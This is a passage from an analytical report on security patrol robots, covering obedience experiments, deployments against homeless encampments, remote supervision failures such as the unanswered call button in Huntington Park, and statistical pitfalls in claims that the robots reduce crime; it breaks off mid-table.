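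HTX described no way for people to contest a message. Because a message was not a fine, a wrongly accused smoker might have had nothing to appeal. But the transport authority's enforcement director hoped the robots would help identify new hotspots, in which case false detections could influence where officers went next. Residents also needed to use Toa Payoh Central, a public place, so avoiding the robots there would have been harder than staying off a private campus in Tempe.

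### Experiments on obedience

Agrawal and Williams (2017), in *Robot authority and human obedience*, set up a robot as a security guard in a publicly accessible building to see who would follow its instructions. On two Sunday afternoons, a PR2, a large two-armed research robot, stood in front of an exit and told people who approached that the exit was closed and that they should use another one 30 metres away. The researchers had not recruited these people, and anyone could walk around the robot and leave.

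In a preliminary test, the robot spoke and held a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78 per cent) took the detour. In the main experiment it had no sign, but it rose and spread its arms if someone kept coming. People rated this version as more aggressive, and only 29 of 48 (60 per cent) obeyed. There is therefore no evidence that intimidation helped. It may have made people less likely to obey, but a difference of this size could also be due to chance or the missing sign.

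How human-like the robot seemed had no clear effect on compliance either. In the field test, people who obeyed the robot rated it only slightly more human-like than those who did not (2.74 against 2.55 out of 5), a difference that could easily be chance. A literature review in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) nevertheless cites Agrawal and Williams as showing that people comply more with a robot guard that seems human-like.

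It is also unclear how much of this was obedience. "This exit is closed" is information as well as an instruction, and someone who believes it will use the other door without accepting that a robot has the authority to give orders. The experiment did not compare the robot with a sign on an ordinary stand, which might have worked just as well.

Other researchers ran a series of online experiments to test whether a robot guard's manners affect how people see it. Americans looked at pictures or animations of a humanoid robot or a man checking people at the entrance to an office building. In the largest experiment, with 213 participants, the polite guard asked, "Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" The rude one said, "Stop! Give me your bag for inspection." The polite guard scored 4.17 out of 5 for fairness and the rude one 2.31. The robot and the man received similar ratings, and whether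 the guard was rude to an old woman or a young man made no significant difference. Participants never had to hand over a bag themselves, so the experiments don't show whether people would obey such a guard.

In the laboratory, people often follow a robot's orders even when they would rather stop. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes an experiment in which a small humanoid got 46 per cent of participants to keep renaming computer files for 80 minutes, even though they had indicated that they wanted to quit. Konrad Maj and colleagues at SWPS University in Poland published a similar experiment in 2025, with either a Pepper humanoid or a human in charge. Obedience was 63 per cent under the robot and 75 per cent under the human. Participants took an average of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human, so those who obeyed the robot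 may have done so half-heartedly.

A robot that runs an experiment gets its authority from the researchers who put it in charge. Chang, Rea and colleagues call this "extrinsically conferred authority" in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, and a police label on a patrol robot has the same effect. They wanted to know whether a robot could gain compliance without such authority, so they designed four behaviours that might suggest unusual ability or a hidden human operator. Their Pepper robot held open-ended conversations, varied its reaction times, moved at an uneven speed and noticed people without looking at them.

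In an online experiment with 942 people, these behaviours made people watching videos of the robot more likely to comply with its requests, even though they rated its authority lower. Apparently, people may do what a robot asks without believing it has the right to ask, so a high rate of compliance would not show that the public accepts robots as guards.

Robots can also fail to influence people. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, Chang and colleagues review an earlier study in which people ignored a robot that asked them to keep a safe distance from each other. In another, a robot that monitored and patrolled was worse at discouraging people from taking food than a human who sat quietly. They also report that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot.

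None of these experiments closely resembles a robot telling a man to move his tent. Using another exit takes less than a minute, and someone watching a video risks nothing by refusing. Laboratory participants are volunteers who know that a university is responsible for them. People on the street may be drunk, asleep, showing off to friends or afraid of the police, and some will meet the same robot every day. Researchers cannot ethically threaten people with arrest to see how they react, so better evidence would have to come from clients, who could record how often people comply with a warning and what happens to those who do not.

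### Moving people on without an order

A robot may be able to make people leave without ordering them to. In early November 2017, the San Francisco SPCA, an animal shelter, began using a K5 to patrol its car park and the public sidewalks around its campus. *Security robot that deterred homeless encampments in the Mission gets rebuke* (San Francisco Business Times, 2017) reported that the shelter wanted to deal with needles, car break-ins and other crime that seemed to come from nearby tent encampments. Its president, Jennifer Scarlett, said the tents, bikes and needles had made the sidewalks unusable. Hiring people to patrol around the clock would have cost too much. The robot rented for about $6 an hour, while the city's minimum wage was $14.

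Scarlett said that once the patrols began, the encampments disappeared and there were fewer break-ins, though she acknowledged the robot might not have been the cause. The Guardian's *Big Brother on wheels?* (2017) reports better evidence of the robot's effect, from people who had camped there. John Alvarado called the K5 "the anti-homeless robot" and said he soon moved his tent half a block away. Lexi Evans and her friends saw police officers approach the robot and began to suspect it was watching them for the police. Their encampment moved around the block.

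TJ Thornton, who still had his tent across the street, liked the robot. It whistled and said hello, and he thought it took some pressure off homeless people, who watched over parked cars because others blamed them for break-ins. But to Alvarado and Evans the robot appeared to have authority, though neither mentioned it giving an order. They inferred its purpose from its route, its lights and who was with it. The SPCA had no power to clear the sidewalk, and the tents Alvarado and Evans described had moved only a short distance.

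The shelter and Knightscope both denied trying to drive homeless people away. In a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database, Knightscope blamed "sensationalized reports". It also told The Guardian that the shelter had a right to protect its property, employees and visitors. Staff had reported harassment on the way to the car park, so the shelter had a reason to patrol the sidewalks. But Scarlett also said she found the robot "much easier to navigate than an encampment", which suggests that she welcomed the tents' disappearance even if that was not the aim.

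Fran Taylor, who lived nearby, complained about the robot's safety and its effect on homeless people. It had approached her while her dog lunged and barked, and stopped about three metres away after she yelled. She wrote to the shelter and city officials, and told the newspaper that the patrols looked like "an obvious attack" on people already struggling to survive in San Francisco.

On 1 December, the city's public works department told the SPCA to get a permit or keep the robot off the sidewalks, with a penalty of up to $1,000 a day if it did neither. The permit scheme that the San Francisco Board of Supervisors was about to adopt covered only delivery robots, so it gave the SPCA no obvious way to comply. The city reportedly objected to the missing permit, not to what had happened to the people in the tents, so with a permit the robot could have returned to the same route.

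The SPCA took the robot off the sidewalks and left Knightscope to talk to the city. After the story spread online, Refinery29 (2017) quoted someone who found it shameful that an organisation that finds homes for animals would treat homeless people this way. People setting up a camp had already put a tarpaulin over the robot, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. Scarlett now reported hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism, and two acts of vandalism at the campus. Morris (2017) reported in *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* that by mid-December the shelter had apologised for its "ill-chosen" words and given up the robot. The outcry also ended the patrols in the car park, where the shelter's legal power had never been in doubt.

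Honolulu police spent about $150,000 of federal pandemic relief on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, which they used at an outdoor site they supervised, where homeless people could legally camp overnight. They used it mainly for health screening rather than patrol. Honolulu Civil Beat (2025) reported that they used it more than 100 times in 2021, for temperature checks, interviews and video appointments with doctors.

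The police argued that the robot protected everyone at the site. Officers and workers had previously spent a lot of time face to face with residents, some of whom had Covid. Staff had to get tested and quarantine for up to two weeks after each possible exposure. Vice's *Police Outsourcing Human Interaction With Homeless People to Boston Dynamics’ Robot Dog* reported a police estimate that the robot could save $117,000 to $242,760 over 90 days, partly by avoiding these absences. The article also compared the robot's main job to that of an $11 thermometer.

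In Euronews' *A useful tool or dehumanising?* (2021), Jongwook Kim of the American Civil Liberties Union of Hawaii argued that people considered this treatment acceptable only because the residents were homeless. Acting Lieutenant Joseph O'Neal said that nobody at the site had called the robot scary or worrying. But residents had reason not to complain, because the police oversaw one of the few places where they could legally sleep. If refusing a scan meant losing a place for the night, even a polite request would have worked like an order, but none of the three reports mentions whether someone could refuse and still stay.

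Kim's objection holds even if nobody was frightened. Keeping a distance was not in itself demeaning, since many people with homes also saw doctors by video during the pandemic, but few of them had a police robot take their temperature. The department's training document prohibited using Spot to intimidate or harm anyone, but it let a commander approve other duties after the pandemic, which was one of Kim's worries. Honolulu Civil Beat found that the police had not used the robot since 2021, although they were still considering it for searches and surveillance.

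Makers can sell robots for moving people on without mentioning homelessness. Daxbot's *Security Patrol* advertises robots that "deter nuisance activity through presence and positive engagement". "Nuisance" can cover breaking a window or loitering, which means staying somewhere without an obvious purpose. An office worker eating lunch on a wall and a homeless man resting on it are both loitering in this sense, but many clients would want only the homeless man to leave.

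### Whether a robot is fairer than a guard

A supporter of patrol robots might reply that a human guard would treat the homeless man worse. On this view, a robot should be fairer because it applies the same rule to everyone and has no discretion to abuse, and less dangerous because it cannot hit anyone.

The claim about equal treatment is plausible for the robot's own part in the process. Suppose the robot sends an alert about anyone who sits on the wall for more than ten minutes, and both men trigger one. The remote monitor sees a suit in one picture and a sleeping bag in the other, and sends a guard only to the homeless man. The robot has treated the two men equally, but the client's security operation has not. Still, the robot can leave a record of both alerts for someone to compare later, whereas a guard who walks past the office worker and wakes the homeless man leaves no such record.

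People can also introduce unequal treatment when they choose where a robot patrols and which rules it enforces. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) reports that police robots have often patrolled low-income Black neighbourhoods, and that New York politicians objected to Digidog's use in public housing. Guards can end up in the same places for the same reasons, so choosing between guards and robots does not solve the problem. A uniform rule can also burden some people more than others, since a ban on sleeping outdoors does not affect people who have a bedroom. In the online experiments, people judged a guard's fairness largely by its manners, so a courteous robot might seem fair even if it patrolled only poor streets.

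The strongest part of the argument is that patrol robots like the K5 and the Daxbot have no way to beat or shoot anyone. Someone who has been assaulted by a guard might reasonably prefer a machine that can only talk. Not every police robot has this limitation. In 2016, Dallas police used a wheeled robot with explosives to kill a sniper. Unarmed robots can still bring people into contact with armed officers. Business Insider reported that police in Mountain View arrested a man accused of drunkenly knocking over a robot outside Knightscope's campus.

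Whether robots reduce violence overall therefore depends partly on how often they lead to police encounters that a guard would have avoided. There seem to be no figures on this. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a guard company in Ohio, told 404 Media that calming a tense situation takes a human touch. She has a commercial interest, but her view is supported by the evening in Tempe, when the robots' warning led to a confrontation and a bystander calmed the men down.

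A guard can use discretion to let a man shelter in a doorway during a storm, but also to excuse his own friends or harass teenagers he dislikes. A robot with a fixed rule does none of these. How much this lack of discretion matters depends on the rule. Hardly anyone needs an exception to a ban on smashing windows, but many people might need one to a ban on staying after ten at night, such as a woman whose lift is late or a man who has suddenly fallen ill. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told 404 Media that AI cannot handle the ambiguous situations guards face every day. Better software might recognise more of these situations, but someone would still have to decide which ones justify an exception.

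In practice, the discretion moves from the guard to people the bystander cannot see. The client sets the ten-minute limit and the closing time, and a remote monitor decides which alerts to pursue. The woman waiting for her lift could explain herself to a guard but not to a recorded message. A client could let a remote monitor waive the rule and have the robot tell people how to reach the monitor. The monitor might show favouritism, as a guard might, but a log of every waiver would make it easier to detect.

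## How an alert or a call for help reaches a human

A remote monitor can send help or make an exception only if she knows that something has happened. The robot's software may alert her, or a bystander may press the call button. Both routes depend on software, telephone numbers and staff rotas that nobody in the park can see, and either can fail while the robot still drives normally.

### What counts as supervision

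In its advertising, Knightscope promises an "accountable human in the loop". Whether that human supervises anything depends on four tests:

- She sees the event, in person or through the robot.
- She understands it well enough to tell a fight from a game.
- She has the power to act, for example by stopping the robot, speaking through it or sending a guard.
- She can act in time to make a difference.

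Several people can pass the tests together if they can contact one another, as when an analyst recognises a fight and calls a guard to break it up. Research on remote operators has concentrated on seeing and understanding. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling drone fleets, describes "situational awareness" as perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, but a person monitoring a robot could do all three and still have nobody to send.

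Humans can supervise a robot's action before, during or after it happens. If the action needs approval first, the robot might hold back a trespass warning until a human operator has checked the picture. This protects bystanders from mistaken orders but does not help someone who is already being attacked.

In live monitoring, the robot acts by itself and a human can interrupt. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) distinguishes operators who watch camera feeds continuously from those who look only when an alert comes in. Waiting for alerts takes much less labour, but the operator sees only what the software flags.

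Reviewing the video afterwards can identify an attacker or expose a bad rule, but it comes too late for the person who needed help and is possible only while the video exists. Under Knightscope's standard contract, the *Machine-as-a-Service Subscription Agreement*, clients can download video for two weeks, after which the company may delete it. The K5 brochure offers 30 days, so under either limit the video may be gone if someone complains more than a month later.

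### The fight in Salt Lake Park

In 2019 a fight broke out in the car park of Salt Lake Park, where Huntington Park's police had stationed their K5 robot. Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pushed its emergency button. It said "step out of the way", she told NBC News. "It just kept ringing and ringing, and I kept pushing and pushing." She thought the robot might need to see her face, so she crouched in front of the camera, but nobody answered.

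Rudy Espericuta, who was with Guebara and her children, then dialled 911. The robot carried on along its usual route, humming its tune. About 15 minutes later, when the fight was over, a woman with a bleeding cut on her head left on a stretcher.

K5s play a phrase when someone blocks their way, and Guebara was standing right next to the robot, so its words were probably not a reply to her. Metro's headline, from one of five reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 77*, still said that the robot told her to go away.

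Her call went to Knightscope because the police had not yet connected the button to their dispatch centre. Only Knightscope could watch the robot's live video. Lozano, the police chief, said the programme was new and his department was still developing its protocols.

The arrangement failed the four tests in different ways:

- **Seeing:** The police received neither the call nor the pictures. Knightscope could receive both, but NBC News does not report whether anyone there noticed.
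- **Understanding:** Nobody at a distance is known to have grasped what was happening. An unanswered ringing line sounds the same whether the caller has seen a fight or is a child playing with the button.
- **Power:** The police could send officers but did not get the call. Knightscope got the call but could at most have spoken through the robot or telephoned the police.
- **Time:** No help came through the robot. The only call known to have reached the emergency services was Espericuta's.

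It is unclear how long Guebara kept pressing before Espericuta phoned, or whether an earlier call would have prevented the woman's injury. The delay may have been only seconds.

An automated classification in the incident database lists AI as the main cause and files the case under "lack of capability or robustness". That seems wrong on the published facts. The problem was where the button's call went and whether anyone there answered, so better software in the robot would not have helped much.

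### What a call button promises

People reasonably expect someone to answer when they press a call button. Without the button, Guebara or Espericuta would probably have called 911 at once. A button that no one answers can be worse than no button because it gives people a reason to wait. It is most dangerous for someone without a phone, who may not look for help elsewhere until she has given up on the robot.

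The police in Dublin, Ohio, had people without phones in mind when they leased a K5 robot, nicknamed DubBot, in 2025. Dexerto's *AI-powered “robo cops” are now patrolling Ohio* quotes Officer Joshua Kirby, who suggested the robot's call button to anyone who needed help and couldn't get to a phone. He said a press would "eventually ring through to our dispatch center", which might mean after a short delay or only once the city had finished connecting the button.

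A photograph accompanying Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, shows a sign at the parking garage where the robot worked. It announced the patrols and asked drivers to yield, but did not mention the button. (DubBot patrolled only the garage. The city had paid for another robot to patrol a park but never deployed it, although some reports placed a robot there.)

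The client chooses the number the button dials, and Knightscope's brochure offers monitoring by the company's own staff only as an extra. A client could therefore connect the button to an office that closes at six, and the robot would look the same after the office had closed.

The maintenance terms in Knightscope's standard contract are also poorly suited to an emergency telephone. Knightscope does not promise uninterrupted service. It tries to fix faults remotely, but otherwise does maintenance on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., unless the order form says otherwise. A fault that occurs on Friday evening and needs a technician could therefore last until Monday. The client receives a credit only if the equipment is offline for more than three consecutive business days and no replacement is available.

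A sensible reason not to connect every button directly to police dispatchers is that some children would probably press it for fun. Children followed the Huntington Park robot around and gave it high fives. An analyst who answered first could screen out these calls, but would have to pick up within seconds and be able to transfer a real emergency. If the analyst did not pick up, the call could go automatically to the dispatchers.

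Lozano defended this as a trial, and trials do need time. A department cannot find out how its dispatchers cope with calls from a robot until they receive some. The difficulties may also have been temporary. When the city renewed the lease in August 2024, Knightscope quoted Lozano in a press release as having had "a great experience integrating the K5 into our City resources". But the press release is the supplier's publicity, and the quote does not mention the button.

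The defence is reasonable for functions that visitors do not rely on, such as sending video to officers' phones, but much weaker for the emergency button. Visitors could not tell that the robot was on trial, and leaving the button unadvertised would do little to stop them relying on it, since it was on the front of a machine marked "POLICE". The department could have put up a sign or taped over the button until the line worked.

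Cities already warn people when nobody monitors other channels live, as the City of Dublin's *Public Safety Technology* page does for the police department's email and traffic-complaint form. A city can also put a person beside the robot until the remote arrangements work, as New York did in Times Square. The City of Detroit (2024) planned to have someone follow each sidewalk robot collecting food waste during pilot periods, to watch it and resolve problems.

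### Knightscope's seven levels

Alerts take a different route because they start with the robot's sensors. In 2026 Knightscope published a seven-level model of how an event moves from detection to the police. The table summarises the maker's own description, and there seems to be no independent account of a site that works this way.

| Level | What happens, according to Knightscope | Human involved |
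|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous detection | Robots, fixed sensors and the client's existing cameras monitor the site | No |
| 2. AI agents | Software sorts events and closes the routine ones | No |
| 3. Orchestrated autonomy | Cameras direct each other, robots move towards the event and loudspeakers play automatic warnings | No |
| 4. Remote analyst | An analyst checks every event the software passes on, and can speak to people or coordinate a response | Yes |
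| 5. Remote supervisor | A supervisor assesses the risk and decides whether to escalate | Yes |
| 6. Guard on site | A guard responds, with live information from the machines and the remote team | Yes |
| 7. Police | Police take part once "the legal threshold is met" | Yes |

Suppose a man is trying car doors in a garage at two in the morning. A camera detects him, the software flags this as unusual, and a K5 robot drives up to him and plays a warning. An analyst looks at the images only after that. She may talk to him through the robot, and her supervisor may send a guard or call the police. If the man has simply forgotten where he parked, the robot will have warned him before the analyst could realise it.

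At the three automatic levels, the software makes two decisions that affect bystanders without anyone approving them beforehand. It can close an event, which may leave someone without help, or play a warning, which may bother someone who has done nothing wrong. An analyst can apologise for a mistaken warning but will not see an event that the software has closed. Knightscope promises to log every AI decision, which would allow later review if somebody went through the closed events.

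Knightscope leaves out error rates, response times and the number of robots each analyst watches. An analyst who took 20 minutes to check each event would still count as "human verification". The company also doesn't explain where a bystander's call enters the seven-level sequence. If the call button dials a number chosen by the client, the call may bypass the sequence entirely.

Knightscope uses its 90 per cent figure both for the share of alerts from older systems that are noise and for the share of events its software settles. These are different claims, because software could close 90 per cent of events and still close some that should have stayed open. The company's catalogue lists Signals, the program meant to do the filtering and connect the levels, among products still under development, so parts of the model may describe a plan.

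Automatic warnings were in use before this model. Fortune (2022) described stationary security kiosks at Dallas Love Field airport that checked whether passengers were wearing masks. A kiosk could give a spoken warning, then a louder and sterner one if the passenger did not comply, and could call on-site security or the police.

### What a filter can lose

The missing error rate matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. A site produces 10 real alerts and 990 false alarms. Software automatically closes 90 per cent of all alerts, including 5 per cent of the real ones.

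| Invented example | Real events | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed by software | 0.5 | 899.5 | 900 |
| Passed to a human | 9.5 | 90.5 | 100 |
| All alerts | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

On average, there is one real event per 2,000 alerts that no human ever sees. At a site with 1,000 alerts a week, that would be about 26 real events a year.

The maker of the same filter could truthfully advertise that more than 99.9 per cent of its closures are correct, because 899.5 of the 900 alerts it closes are false alarms. Yet the filter misses one real event in twenty. A client who asks about "accuracy" needs to find out which of these figures the maker means.

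The filter may still be better than no filter. Without it, analysts have to check 1,000 alerts to find 10 real events, and people who see that many false alarms are likely to become careless. Suppose they would miss 15 per cent of the real events without the filter, but 3 per cent of those that reach them with it. Analysts working without the filter would then miss 1.5 real events, compared with about 0.8 missed by the software and analysts together.

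To check whether this holds at a real site, the client would have to measure both kinds of miss. Spot checks of closed alerts are inefficient, because at these rates staff would have to review about 1,800 closures to find one mistake. Staging events would be better. If actors faked 100 falls and break-ins over several months and five never reached an analyst, the client would have a rough error rate for the filter.

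### How many robots one person can watch

An alert that gets through the filter may still have to wait for the analyst. Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle "fan-out", and estimate it from how long a robot works unaided and how long it needs attention. If each robot needs one minute of attention in every ten, one person can in theory handle ten, provided no two need attention at the same time.

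Estimates of how many robots one person can handle vary widely by task. In a search-and-rescue exercise, *Plan or not* (2014) put this number, called the fan-out, at 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. *HELP* (2026) reports two people supervising twelve robots that were learning tasks such as inserting test tubes. But one of the two was on site to watch and reset the robots, and someone monitoring a security robot from another state has no such colleague unless the client pays for one.

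*Reverse to Advance* (2026) calculates the load on one operator from measurements of a single robot. During one task, the robot ran for 1,909 seconds and needed 45 seconds of help. Ten robots doing that task would therefore occupy the operator for 10 × 45 ÷ 1,909, or about 24 per cent of the time. Across the four tasks, the result for ten robots ranged from 8.5 to 31 per cent. The paper cautions that these averages do not limit how many alerts arrive together or how long each one waits, even though they seem to leave the operator plenty of spare time.

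In another invented example, each of ten patrol robots needs attention 3 per cent of the time, independently of the others. When one sends an alert, the chance that at least one of the other nine also needs attention is 1 − 0.97⁹, or about 24 per cent. The overlap could be worse in practice, because a storm or a power cut may set off every robot on a site at once.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025), which tested ways of helping automated vehicles past road works from a distance, found that operators were more satisfied with two simultaneous requests than with one. It suggests that the number of vehicles one operator can handle depends largely on how long a vehicle can wait and how many missed requests are acceptable. If so, a single ratio of robots to monitors makes little sense for security, because a K5 stuck behind a shopping trolley can wait ten minutes, but a person pressing its call button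 should be answered first.

The operators in that study were also alert and rested, unlike someone monitoring robots near the end of a night shift. Zhou and colleagues tracked the gaze of people watching two robots, each with three camera views, and found some patterns that participants shared and others that varied from person to person. They left larger fleets for future work. None of these studies tested people who monitor patrol robots, so there is little basis for judging a security company's staffing, even if it published the numbers.

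### What clients put in writing

Few public documents explain who must respond to an alert or call for help from a patrol robot, and how quickly. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the magazine Governing that most police departments have no policy on the acceptable use of robots and drones.

The New York Police Department (NYPD) has a policy that covered the K5 robot in Times Square. Under it, personnel at remote monitors could receive the robot's pictures and sound and talk with people near it. A supervisor had to approve sending out a camera device in advance, but not each thing it did there. The policy does not specify who answers a call for help, how many people watch the monitors or how soon someone must respond.

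In 2019, MuckRock asked the city of Huntington Park for any training material on using and sharing data from its Knightscope robot, and the city replied that none existed (*Knightscope Contracts/Communications*, 2019).

Cities could make more specific commitments, as they do for other machines. Dublin publishes a response time of 90 seconds or less for the drones it sends to emergencies, along with a policy on their use. Detroit's plan for the food-waste robots specified one remote human for each robot in challenging situations. That ratio would be expensive for a routine patrol, but residents could check whether the city kept to it.

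### Door alarms at San Antonio's airport

San Antonio's airport tried out a K5 in 2024 to help handle alarms on doors to restricted areas. These alarms went off every day, often by accident, and federal rules require the airport to respond. The airport's director, Jesus Saenz, told the city council that the robot would work in secured areas, away from the public. It would communicate with the command centre so that an official could look at the badge of whoever had set off an alarm and check that the person was cleared for access.

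On paper, this passes all four tests. An official sees the badge through the robot, checks it against the records and can send someone while the person is still at the door. The San Antonio Report also said that an employee would supervise the robot in the early stages, that Knightscope would send someone to service it every two weeks, and that the airport could end the contract after as little as 30 days. The council approved the contract by seven votes to three. Jalen McKee-Rodriguez, who voted against it, worried about surveillance and pointed to other cities that had given up on Knightscope's robots.

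Knightscope announced that the airport had received its K5, but the test went badly. Spokesperson Ana Flores told 404 Media that the robot struggled with badge scanning, communication and navigation. The Star-Telegram reported that it also had trouble playing public messages and providing reliable video and audio. Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen* also mentions problems with camera focus.

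These faults affected every stage of the plan. If the robot cannot find the door, the official sees nothing. If the badge is blurred, she cannot tell whether the person is allowed there, and without working audio she cannot ask. Even a faultless K5 might have been too slow, because at its walking pace it would take nearly four minutes to reach a door 300 metres away. Someone who had opened the door by mistake might well have left by then.

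The airport turned down the lease and sent the robot back. It paid no annual fee, on the grounds that the project had never got beyond a free testing period. The trial had given the K5 a definite job, so staff could tell that the robot was not doing it. The door alarms also did not depend on the robot, and when it failed to turn up, staff could presumably go to the door themselves.

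## Whether patrol robots reduce crime

Some patrol robots film people without their consent or tell them to move on. Owners usually justify this by saying that the robot makes the place safer. If it does not, bystanders bear the burden without the benefit. San Antonio's airport could see within a month that its K5 robot was not handling door alarms. It is harder to check whether a robot prevents crime, partly because "crime prevention" can refer to several different benefits.

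Suppose a thief walks into a garage at night to break into cars. If he sees the robot and leaves, it has deterred him. If he stays and the robot sends an alert, it has detected him, and a guard may arrive in time. If nobody reacts but the police later recognise him on the video, the robot has supplied evidence. The robot's presence may also reassure drivers, whether or not it ever stops a thief.

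Deterrence lowers the number of recorded crimes, but detection can raise it by picking up offences that would have gone unreported. A robot that logs no incidents may therefore be deterring crime very well or failing to detect it. Police case files show whether the robot has provided evidence, but the only way to find out whether it reassures people is to ask them. A client has to decide which of these effects it is paying for before it can judge whether the robot works.

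### How many deployments have lasted

In an August 2026 count for 404 Media, Proof News found at least 21 American patrol robot deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. Most of the cancelled contracts were Knightscope's.

Thirteen out of 21 is 62 per cent, but this is not a failure rate. Some property owners never told the reporters whether their contracts were still running, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower, because news outlets are more likely to report a cancellation than a robot that patrols a private car park for years without incident.

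Deployments also end for reasons unrelated to crime. The animal shelter in San Francisco gave up its robot after a public outcry, although its president had reported fewer break-ins. Salem, Oregon, ran out of money for robot security. Daxbot, which made Salem's robots, is moving into checking whether sidewalks are accessible to disabled people, and at least nine cities have hired it to do this since September 2025. New York let its subway pilot expire and did not tell reporters why. San Antonio and Dublin, Ohio, gave up their robots because of how they performed, but neither city had measured an effect on crime.

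Knightscope's own count of 434 clients across its whole business looks much better, and Huntington Park has kept renewing its lease. A renewal is better evidence than a testimonial because the client has to pay for it. But a city may renew because residents like the robot or because cancelling would be embarrassing, so renewals do not show that crime fell.

### Dublin's ten months

The pilot in Dublin, a suburb of Columbus, is unusually well documented because the police had to report on it in public meetings. Before the launch, deputy chief Greg Lattanzi said that robots would help the department make the most of its resources, according to WHIO. The city's podcast described them as crime deterrents and additional "eyes" that would patrol around the clock. The robots also had call buttons, so the city was hoping for faster help as well as deterrence and detection.

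DubBot, a K5, started work in the Rock Cress parking garage on 25 July 2025. A month later, a council member asked how many encounters it had had and how effective it was. According to Dublin City Council's *Minutes of Meeting* (2025), it had no documented encounters yet, and the police promised statistics for the next quarter. The police also reported 46 drone deployments since mid-July and described three successes in detail.

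In January 2026 a member of the police chief's advisory committee asked for metrics and success stories about the robot. Lattanzi replied that the department would share its findings after it finished evaluating the robot. He mentioned "limited engagement" so far and challenges with the new technology, according to the City of Dublin's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

The city retired DubBot on 12 May 2026, saying it "did not fully meet our operational needs". A spokesperson told Vugrincic that in nearly ten months the robot had not identified any criminal incidents, issued any tickets or helped with any arrests. Fox News columnist Knutsson reported that the city had collected no other performance metrics because it saw the pilot as a test of the robot before any expansion. This explanation is odd, because a city would seem to need such metrics most when deciding whether to expand.

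News reports put Dublin's cost at either about $67,000 or about $128,000, depending on whether they subtract an expected refund. The city had planned to spend $238,440 on two robots over two years and paid $128,080 for the first. Development work and limited infrastructure in Riverside Crossing Park kept the second out of service. Knutsson reported that the city expected about $60,500 back from Knightscope, which would reduce the final cost to $67,548.

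The robot cost an average of about $9.70 an hour over 291 days and nights. A private guard earns an average of about $40,000 a year, or roughly $19 an hour, according to official figures cited by 404 Media. The robot's hourly cost was about half a guard's wage, but a guard can also walk someone to her car.

The garage may also have been the wrong place to look for crime. When a council member asked in August 2025 where cars were being stolen, Lattanzi named hotels and major shopping areas. A robot in a hotel car park would have had more crime to deter and detect, although the city would have needed the owner's permission to put it there.

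### What zero incidents can mean

DubBot's record fits three explanations. Thieves may have stayed away because of the robot, they may have come undetected, or there may have been no crime to prevent. The city could check the second by comparing the robot's log with drivers' reports to the police, looking for crimes such as smashed windows for which the robot sent no alert. The other two are much harder to tell apart, because in both cases no crime occurred.

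Chance also makes it harder to tell whether a robot has reduced crime. If crimes happen independently at an average of λ per period, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k crimes as λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. The reports on DubBot do not give the garage's crime rate, so this example assumes that it would normally average one crime in ten months. Then λ is 1, and the chance of no crime in ten months is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, even if the robot has no effect.

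If the robot halved the crime rate, the chance of ten months without a crime would rise to about 61 per cent. Someone who initially thought the robot equally likely to halve crime or do nothing should, after ten crime-free months, be about 62 per cent confident that it halved crime. If the robot had no effect, the chance of the garage remaining crime-free would take 30 months to fall to 5 per cent.

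Even if crime fell in the garage, the robot might not be the cause. After the pilot began, the City of Dublin also added gate arms at the entrance and exit, as well as mirrors, which could explain the fall.

A comparison with the previous year would also have made the robot look effective, because theft was already falling across the city. Dublin recorded 210 thefts from vehicles in 2023, 146 in 2024 and 89 in 2025. The first drop, of 30 per cent, came before DubBot arrived. The second, of 39 per cent, was citywide, and one robot that spent five months of the year in one garage can hardly have caused it.

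### Salem and the quiet month

In a three-month pilot that ended in April 2026, Salem used three Daxbots to deter trespassing in a downtown parking garage. The robots recorded licence plates, photographed vehicles that broke the parking rules and shared data with the police. Complaints about the garage were "drastically down" after the pilot, but police sergeant Trevor Morrison told 404 Media that it was unclear whether the cause was traffic-calming devices or "residual results from the Daxbot patrols".

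Complaints may have fallen after the robots left because the people they had moved on found somewhere else to go and did not come back. But a rise in complaints would also have looked like evidence that the patrols had worked. Since either result could count in the robots' favour, the figures are not a test of whether the robots helped. Complaints are also an uncertain measure of crime, since people may complain about noise or skateboarding, or stop complaining because nothing happens.

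The drop may also have been partly luck. If a car park averages four crime reports a month, then by the Poisson formula it will have one report or none in about 9 per cent of months, or roughly one month a year, even if nothing changes. If a robot arrives just before such a month, its maker can truthfully advertise a reduction of at least 75 per cent.

Clients who order robots when crime is high are more likely to credit them with a fall that would have happened anyway. Suppose a hundred car parks each average four crime reports a month. In any given month, about five of them will have eight or more reports by chance. If the managers of those five each lease a robot, their car parks will average about four reports the next month, so crime will seem to have at least halved even if the robots do nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

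The City of Dublin's minutes for July 2026 record 24 motor vehicle thefts in the first half of the year, with only two in June, although the police chief warned that the data might be slightly incomplete. Thefts averaged 4.4 a month from January to May. At that rate, about 19 per cent of months would have two thefts or fewer by chance. DubBot had left in May, but if it had started work in June, someone might well have credited it with the drop.

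Crimes also come in clusters, which the Poisson formula does not account for. In the spring of 2026, a single incident at Dublin hotels affected about 15 vehicles, according to the City of Dublin's minutes for May. If the imaginary car park still averaged four reports a month, but they came in sprees of four, it would have no reports in 37 per cent of months, compared with 2 per cent if the crimes were independent. Real car parks probably lie somewhere in between, so a quiet month is even weaker evidence than the simple calculation suggests.

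### The maker's crime figures

Knightscope's *It’s All About the Results!* (2026) lists before-and-after results from six clients and describes them as "real data".

| Client | Before the robot | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
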